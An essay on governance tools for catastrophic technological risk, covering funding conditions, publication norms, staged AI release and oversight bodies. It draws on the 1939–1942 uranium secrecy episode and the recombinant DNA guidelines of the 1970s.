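# Governance tools for catastrophic technological risk: funding conditions, publication norms, staged release and oversight bodies

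## Four governance tools and the engineering alternative

Some scientific research, and some of the products it leads to, could cause harm that societies would struggle to recover from. Research funders, journals, companies and governments try to reduce that risk in two broad ways, governance and engineering. Governance means deciding which work gets money, what researchers publish, who receives the resulting technology and who must approve each step. Engineering means changing the technology, or the defences around it, so that misuse and accidents do less damage. Physicists argued about withholding uranium research in 1939, biologists argued about spliced DNA in the 1970s, and AI companies are having much the same argument about their models in 2026.

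There is no agreed threshold for "catastrophic". The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that could seriously harm or set back human civilization worldwide, and "existential risk" as the potential for human extinction. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies. California's legislature set a far lower threshold for AI in SB 53, a September 2025 law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

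An accident could easily meet California's definition and fall far short of the federal one, but both definitions cover large amounts of harm that occur at once. Car regulators can learn from many small failures and tighten the rules over time. With a pathogen or a weapon design, the first failure may be catastrophic, so those who govern such work have to act mostly on forecasts.

### From grant to release

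A university team might study how an animal virus could adapt to humans, so that health agencies can recognise dangerous strains early. This is dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results could also help someone do serious harm. Such research is common in biology because much of the knowledge that helps doctors fight a disease is knowledge of how the disease works.

The project begins with a grant application, where a funder can set a funding condition, a rule the team must follow to receive or keep the money. The strictest condition is a refusal to fund the project, which takes effect before the dangerous knowledge exists. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) mentions this option, investing less in finding certain things out, as an alternative to bans and secrecy. But a funding condition binds only people who want that funder's money, and the work may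 move to another sponsor or country.

An oversight body, which is a committee, auditor or agency, may review the plan before the experiment starts. It can advise on risky work or, if it has the power, block it. Oversight can also continue long after planning. Under SB 53, for instance, the largest AI developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

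Once the team has results, its members have to decide what to do with them. A publication norm is a shared convention about what to publish, when, in how much detail and to whom. Researchers might leave out a method, or a journal editor might ask a security expert to read the manuscript first. Such norms often have no legal force, so they depend on people choosing to follow them.

The last point is release, when a finding has become something others can use. In a staged release, the developer makes a technology available in steps, with time between them to watch for harm and prepare. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text-writing model GPT-2. Restricted access is similar, but the developer gives the technology only to vetted users. An AI company that trains a model with its investors' money may never apply for a grant, in which case funding conditions don't apply and only the publication norm,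 staged release and the oversight body remain.

Risk engineering reduces risk by technical means such as containment, filters, screening, patches or safer design. In biology, a company that makes DNA to order can screen each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens and refuse suspicious ones. In AI, a developer can train a model to decline requests for help with an attack, and add filters to catch what the training misses. A determined opponent may still get around either safeguard. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can strip the guardrails from a model with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Engineering also often depends on governance, because somebody has to build the safeguard, pay for it and keep it switched on.

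### Information hazards

Most of these tools restrict knowledge in some way, which conflicts with the usual presumption that more knowledge is better. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information, as distinct from the harm that falsehoods can do.

Bostrom's scheme helps with decisions about publication because it divides hazards by what gets passed on. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a competent reader could develop alone. Knowing that a bomb is possible, for example, may be enough to set a rival to work. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already in print, because an adversary faces a huge number of possible ways to do harm, and a worried expert who points out the most potent one shortens the search.

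A journal that removes the methods section from a paper therefore withholds the data but still publishes the idea. It may also make the attention hazard worse, since an adversary who notices the concealment learns that there is something worth finding. Bostrom does not advocate general secrecy. Insiders have often used secrecy to protect their own status, ignorance can also be dangerous, and in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing. Exceptions to the norm of truthful reporting may also weaken the norm itself, a harm that is not visible in any single case.

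### What delay buys

Scientific discoveries rarely stay secret, because other researchers can make them independently. Withholding a result mostly delays its spread, and how useful the delay is depends on what defenders do in that time.

Suppose a laboratory discovers a dangerous technique today, and other groups are on course to find and publish it in six months. Defenders need nine months to protect against it, starting when they hear of it. For simplicity, suppose also that attackers can use the technique as soon as they learn it.

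| What the laboratory does | Attackers can use it from | Defenders are ready at | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | month 0 | month 9 | 9 |
| Withholds it and tells nobody | month 6 | month 15 | 9 |
| Withholds it and warns defenders | month 6 | month 9 | 3 |

Silence alone delays the nine-month exposure by six months but doesn't shorten it. Delay plus a private warning cuts the exposure to three months, and would eliminate it if the defensive work took five months. The middle row is somewhat optimistic, because if the people who rediscover the technique are attackers, they won't publish, and defenders may first hear of it once they are under attack.

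The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this window an "adaptation buffer". In AI the window closes because the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner favours modest delays, and wants defenders to use them for work such as training power grid operators, improving vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, makes a similar case about pandemics, combining delay with systems that detect new threats and prevent nearly all infections.

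Estimates of the gap in hacking ability support the six-month figure. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) estimated that the best open-weight model's hacking-related abilities matched those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor. The gap in general ability looks shorter. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open-weight model 93 days behind on December 3. These estimates use different measures, and a lag on a benchmark is only a rough guide to when an attacker could do real damage. Still, anyone planning a defence against AI misuse should probably assume the lag will be a matter of months.

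In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that this is enough to justify restrictions. They accept that limits on access may help in the short run, but argue that the limits fall on toolmakers and lawful users rather than attackers, and must become more intrusive as the technology gets cheaper. They would put the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and note that automated tools for finding software flaws were freely available for years and became a mainstay of defence. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that controlling what developers build and how it spreads becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

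Toner's position is close to this one. The harder problem for everyone is the assumption, in the third row of the table, that defenders will act. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming, and Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard to make.

### The unilateralist's curse

A delay also ends as soon as one person who has the result decides to share it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why someone is likely to share it too soon, even if everyone means well.

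In their model, N agents can each take some action alone, and each wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm. Nobody knows its true value. Each agent makes an estimate, and each estimate contains a random error. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. All N agents hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

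P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N

If 20 research groups hold the same dangerous result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 10 groups it would be 40%, and with 50 it would be 92%.

The calculation assumes that the groups err independently, but real groups read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If all 20 always made the same mistake together, the chance would drop back to 5%. The 64% is best read as an illustration of how fast the risk can grow with the number of decision-makers.

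The mechanism resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay. The average of many estimates may be quite accurate, but when anyone can act alone, the most optimistic agent determines whether the action is taken. Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to correct for this. Agents can pool what they know, though with an information hazard, pooling may itself leak the dangerous information. Each can demand a wider margin before acting, by asking what the action is worth given that everyone else considered it and declined. Or they can agree to defer to a law, a vote or a shared procedure. Examples include the screening that a group of journals introduced after two worrying papers in the early 2000s, and the pause that American microbiologists agreed on in 1974.

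The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If 20 reviewers can each block a project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, a good project will be blocked 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and it is a reason to be careful about adding oversight bodies.

Bostrom and colleagues raise an obvious objection to their own case for conformity, which is that a good deal of progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successful mavericks better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess of unilateral action did them good. The second answer is a substantial concession, because it makes the case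 for conformity depend on how timid a field already is. They suspect that modern science, with its prizes for being first, is not very timid.

Other critics think people overuse the idea. The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop others from acting. Another, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects to treating it as a flaw in every kind of agent. That objection seems right and fits the original paper, since agents who know about the problem and raise their threshold for acting can avoid much of the damage.

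### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

Publication is often the best defence available, because people can't fix a weakness they haven't heard of. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe start with what each side would know anyway. Publishing a result adds little danger if attackers would soon discover it on their own or already share it among themselves, and it adds little safety if defenders would discover it on their own. They reject one popular version of this argument, that another group will soon publish the result anyway. Every group could say this, so researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

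The next factor is the ability to use the result. The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone": skilled enough to apply the finding but not to make it. Which people are in this zone depends on what the authors release. A scientific insight helps strong teams that had come close to finding it themselves. Working code helps weaker teams, and a trained AI model helps people who could not have afforded to train it. Authors therefore have many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

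The remaining question is whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Shevlane and Dafoe imagine someone publishing uranium enrichment research in the 1960s. The research would have helped India and Pakistan make weapons that could destroy cities, but it wouldn't have helped either country protect its own cities, for example by building bunkers. A finding about a virus can likewise help attackers more than defenders if nobody knows how to make a vaccine.

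Software is close to the opposite case. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover them unaided. This is why security researchers favour coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. In the argument over GPT-2, OpenAI borrowed a term from this tradition when it described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and its critics replied with security researchers' case for openness.

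Shevlane and Dafoe think the analogy fails for much AI research, because the weakness that AI exploits is often a social habit. In their example, criminals committed fraud by using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to. Automatic detection of AI output may help, but attackers can train against a detector. The team that built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that the articles that evaded its own detector were harder to detect afterwards. Even a good voice detector might require someone to monitor ordinary phone calls.

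Defenders of openness fairly replied that since two master's students had rebuilt GPT-2, a malicious state surely could. Shevlane and Dafoe grant that some states could, but argue that most wrongdoers are less capable than a state and that copying a published idea is easier than coming up with it. They tentatively conclude that publication will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They count only deliberate misuse and leave out the scientific and economic benefits of openness, which could outweigh the harm.

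Their reasoning depends on where the weakness lies, so it does not treat all AI research alike. Voice cloning exploits people's habit of trusting familiar voices, which may take a generation to change. When a model finds software flaws, the code's owners can repair them if they hear in time and have the staff.

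## Physicists withhold uranium research, 1939–1942

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process physicists soon named fission. The news reached New York in January 1939 and alarmed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis. If each split nucleus released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb.

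Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He had taken out a patent on the idea and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes a cool response. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from the patent, and found scientific secrecy alien.

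### Szilard's request and Joliot's refusal

At Columbia University, Szilard took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, whose first response was "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

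On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few that could do the decisive experiment. He warned of bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". But the papers of Joliot and Szilard show that the approach was tentative. Szilard called the letter a precaution, meant to explain a cable he might send later if American physicists agreed to hold back results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and said nothing about secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

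The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he deferred to the majority and asked the journal to delay the papers.

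When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which largely determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He also thought Joliot would have to withhold his results if the Americans withheld theirs, because they could read his work but he couldn't read theirs.

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a proposal. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, authors would share manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy could work but went along with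 the plan, which left only the French to agree.

Joliot's group replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported neutron emission in February. That report was about a different effect, the release of a small number of delayed neutrons that Szilard thought harmless, and he cabled back to say so. Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now". On 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and Columbia released its own papers.

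Joliot gave his reasons in a letter of 19 April. Other laboratories were working on the question, the press had already explained how much energy fission might release, and an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research. He told Szilard that these were his only reasons, but members of the team later recalled several more, which Weart collected. They believed in the international fellowship of science. They expected someone else to publish first, and feared that losing priority would cost them money for nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb. As far as they knew, the request came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. They also doubted that anyone could keep the Germans from seeing manuscripts that were circulating in four countries.

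Much of this was reasonable. The only bomb physicists then imagined, a mass of several tons of natural uranium, was a remote prospect. But the French wrongly believed that laboratories everywhere were chasing the same result, when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. The episode looks like a case of the unilateralist's curse, made worse because each side thought more laboratories were competing than actually were.

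The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart credits the paper with setting off official research in both countries. It's hard to say how long silence would have delayed the German programme, since fission was a German discovery and already in print.

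### The Breit committee

In July 1939 Szilard told Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still establish "a sort of second line of defense". The outbreak of war in September led scientists in France, Britain and Germany to stop publishing on fission, but Americans continued.

Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act, but in April 1940 an admiral suggested only that the physicists censor themselves. By then Szilard had withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed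 to delay publication.

On 15 June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, now called neptunium. Making it was the first step on Turner's route to plutonium, although McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested that the letter revealed too much.

The protest strengthened a plan already under way. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council. Henry Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates the proposal to April, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. In a 1975 interview with Weart, *Gregory Breit*, Breit recalled that some people at the meeting were sceptical and that one of them later admitted he had been wrong. He also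 recalled leaving Szilard off his list of advisers because some people were prejudiced against Szilard.

Under Breit's plan, editors sent him any paper they were unsure about. He mailed it to a small group of physicists, who decided whether it was safe to print, and he told the editor their decision. The group cleared some papers and held back the rest. Within a few weeks the system covered all American research on fission. It was voluntary, and the government took no part in it.

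Breit also had to address the fear of losing priority, which had worried the French. He told editors that he expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, each with its original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Glenn Seaborg's team followed this pattern after discovering plutonium in December 1940. According to Inference (2021), the team submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, and the details weren't published until after the war. An early date protects a claim to a discovery but does little for a young physicist who needs publications to get a job. Szilard had seen this problem and suggested paying such physicists extra from a special fund, apparently without result.

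Smyth called the arrangement very successful and congratulated the country's scientists on their complete cooperation. He also noted that most American physicists soon moved to war work and the number of papers sent to the committee fell almost to zero. Physicists therefore had to resist the ordinary pressure to publish for only a year or two.

### Did withholding the graphite result matter?

The best-known claim in favour of the policy concerns a measurement that physicists at Columbia withheld shortly before Breit's system began. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, measured here in millibarns (1 millibarn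 is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres).

In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption at 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make a graphite reactor plausible. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, the head of the physics department, sided with Szilard. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured 7.5 millibarns, just under the 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project relied on heavy water from then on and never obtained enough.

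Weart argues that the Columbia figure could have led the Germans to take a different approach, and that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist in the German project, also blamed Bothe's measurement after the war, attributing the error to air between the graphite blocks.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account. They recalculated the wartime results from the original reports. Bothe had let neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite, measured how far they got (the diffusion length, L), and worked out the absorption from

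σ_a = 1 / (3 N² σ_s L²)

Here N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, and σ_s is the cross section for neutrons that bounce off carbon without being absorbed. Both the Germans and the Americans took σ_s from a 1935 measurement that was about a fifth too low, so their absorption figures came out too high. Park and colleagues' corrected values still leave the German graphite well behind:

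| Graphite | Absorption as reported (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Corrected impurities (as parts per million of boron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, used by Bothe in 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Standard American plates, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon, modern value | – | 3.2 | – |

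Bothe's graphite was poor because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can ruin a moderator. Air gaps can't explain the result, because even 1% of air would have more than doubled the absorption. Fermi's 3.0 was close to the modern value for pure carbon, but Park and colleagues attribute the match to experimental errors, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

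In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle also measured the boron within months of Bothe's experiment, and the army knew of it when it reviewed the project in February 1942. The army concluded that producing purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers needed the remaining coke. The Americans only just succeeded, and they needed an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces, and a government order that took over a manufacturer's production.

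Park and colleagues seem right about the materials, but the secrecy could still have been useful. Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3 millibarns in 1939. An American paper with the same number would have given Bothe good reason to suspect the graphite before ruling out carbon. Germany would still have lacked the coke, and a working reactor would still have been a long way from a bomb. The physicist Klaus Gottstein argues that Germany gave up on a bomb because it looked too slow and expensive to help win the war. On this evidence, withholding the figure probably prolonged German scientists' confusion but is unlikely to have decided whether Germany got a bomb.

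### What Flerov noticed

The policy also had a drawback, because readers could see that papers were missing. Time magazine reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, was serving in the armed forces when he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred a secret project, which made the journals' silence an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet nuclear research resume, according to a New York Review of Books review of the historian David Holloway's work.

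The influence of Flerov's letter is easy to exaggerate. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Stalin did authorise new research that September, but Soviet spies were also gathering information about the British project and later the American one, as Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* describes. Soviet physicists could learn far more from stolen documents than from the absence of fission papers in journals. A steady supply of harmless fission papers might have hidden that absence, but by 1942 few American physicists had time to write them.

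### Why the agreement held in 1940

Few laboratories could do the important experiments, and nearly every major American physics paper went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. Both were already true in 1939, when Szilard's plan failed, so they can't be the whole explanation.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed mainly because of the war. French and British physicists had already stopped publishing because of it, so Breit needed only American journals to cooperate, whereas Szilard had needed a pact among four countries. The war also gave physicists a common enemy. As German troops pursued the defeated French army, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that Americans were now "essentially on a war basis". Breit was also a member of the National Academy of Sciences, which gave him an authority with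 editors that Szilard lacked. Editors were again central to the dispute over the bird flu papers of 2011, but that time there was no war to bring the two sides to agreement.

The consensus on secrecy broke down soon after the war. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today) how former bomb scientists campaigned against keeping nuclear technology secret, arguing that there was "no secret to be kept". In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details, despite the War Department's objections.

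## Recombinant DNA: from a voluntary pause to conditions on grants

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer of the University of California and Stanley Cohen of Stanford found a practical way to do this. They used enzymes to cut DNA at particular sequences, then joined a fragment to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid copies the foreign gene along with its own genes. This let biologists study one gene at a time, and companies soon saw that bacteria might make human proteins such as insulin.

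The usual host was the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, biologists had used it for decades because it grew easily and was not virulent. But strains of *E. coli* also live in the human gut, where they can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. An escaped laboratory bacterium might spread a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* recounts that some people even feared it might transmit cancer.

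### The Berg letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In 1973 scientists at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy chose Berg to lead a committee. The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues), appeared in *Science* in July 1974.

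The eleven signatories asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They wanted colleagues to think carefully before inserting any other animal DNA, since it might contain sequences related to tumour viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting in early 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen.

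Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Time's *Doomsday* compared it with the physicists' request of 1939, which had failed within weeks. Unlike Szilard's tentative private letter, the 1974 request was public and backed by the Academy. Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to gain from pressing ahead, both signed it. The request was also narrower and had a natural end point in the meeting planned for the following year. It was easier to police, too. Szilard wanted physicists to do the experiments and hide the results, so nobody could tell who was complying. A biologist who broke the 1974 pause would have had to keep the results secret or publish evidence of the breach.

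### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists from several countries, joined by lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what terms.

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if researchers contained the new organisms. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) called for researchers to plan containment as part of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. Because these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", protection would start strict and change as evidence arrived.

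| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Laboratory | Host organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary laboratory strains |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Ordinary strains until safer ones become available |
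| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Strains with a much reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Work whose products could seriously endanger staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air | Rigorously tested strains that grow only in the laboratory |

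Some experiments were too dangerous for any of these levels. Researchers would continue to defer work with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

The weakened hosts were the most original part of the plan. Air locks and safety cabinets protect the public only while people use them correctly, but a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory is still fairly safe if someone spills it. Such hosts were not yet available for general use, but Berg and colleagues expected them to improve safety by "many orders of magnitude" and insisted that researchers test them before relying on them.

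In June 1976 NIH turned these principles into its Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules, which set four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). EK2 required a host so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the special conditions of the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size might leave up to ten survivors. The Guidelines therefore combined weakened hosts with physical barriers.

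Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, spent more than a year building a safer host by disabling a strain of *E. coli* until it could not tolerate bile and needed nutrients that the human gut does not supply. NIH certified the strain for EK2 work, but researchers found it frustratingly hard to grow, partly because of the defects that made it safe.

NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories, but it could attach conditions to its grants. An institution that wanted the money had to set up a local biosafety committee to check that each project used the right containment. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which NIH had created in late 1974 in response to Berg's letter, sat above the local committees. It reviewed unusual experiments and advised NIH on changes to the rules. The funding condition created demand for engineering that few biologists would otherwise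 have had a reason to do, and it let NIH adjust the requirements without going back to Congress.

Enforcement was less impressive. In *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, Edward Hammond (2020), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, complains that NIH has never cut off an institution's recombinant DNA funding, even when the institution's biosafety committee had not met for years. NIH did punish at least one individual, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, withdrawing some of his grants after he used recombinant DNA on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980 without the required approval. Hammond attributes the general leniency to a conflict of interest, because an agency that penalises a laboratory also calls into question its own decision to fund it.

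### Cambridge and the companies

People who lived near the laboratories had no say until the summer of 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend P3 and P4 work while a board of local residents studied the question.

None of the board's members was a molecular biologist. After months of testimony from both sides, they recommended allowing P3 work with some safeguards beyond NIH's. In February 1977 the council turned this into an ordinance, the first in the country on recombinant DNA. It applied to everyone in the city, including companies, and banned P4 work. Residents with no stake in the research had reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, though many scientists had dreaded the outcome.

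Cambridge's rules covered companies that took no NIH money, which NIH could not require to follow its Guidelines. Bills in Congress to extend the Guidelines to industry failed in 1977 and 1978, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Most companies said they would comply anyway. From 1980 NIH ran a voluntary scheme under which companies could submit their plans to the RAC in confidence. Companies had good reasons to take part, since an accident would have brought lawsuits and perhaps the legislation they had just avoided, but no outsider could check those that didn't.

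The rules affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. A Harvard team wanted to use natural human DNA, which required P4 containment, so in 1978 it took its experiment to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England. Genentech and its academic partners instead built the gene chemically. The rules were looser for synthetic DNA, and the Genentech group won the race that year.

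The Harvard trip was a case of displacement, in which restricted work moves elsewhere. It was fairly benign because the team went abroad to find stricter containment. Local regulation also did not keep the biotechnology industry out of Cambridge. Biogen opened there a few years after the ordinance, and many other companies followed.

### How the rules loosened

The first reassuring evidence concerned the host bacterium, K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Specialists in gut infections who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that it was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. After decades in laboratories, it colonised the human gut poorly, and a single inserted gene would not restore everything it had lost.

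NIH scientists also tested the cancer scenario directly. In a high-containment laboratory, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than in the virus itself. Some critics replied that one virus could not represent all others, and that the DNA had kept some ability to infect in a few preparations. These were fair points about the experiment's limits, but the specific fear behind the second half of Berg's request now looked much less justified.

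NIH relaxed the Guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s most routine experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the Guidelines voluntary. The RAC rejected the proposal in 1982, so compliance remained a condition of funding.

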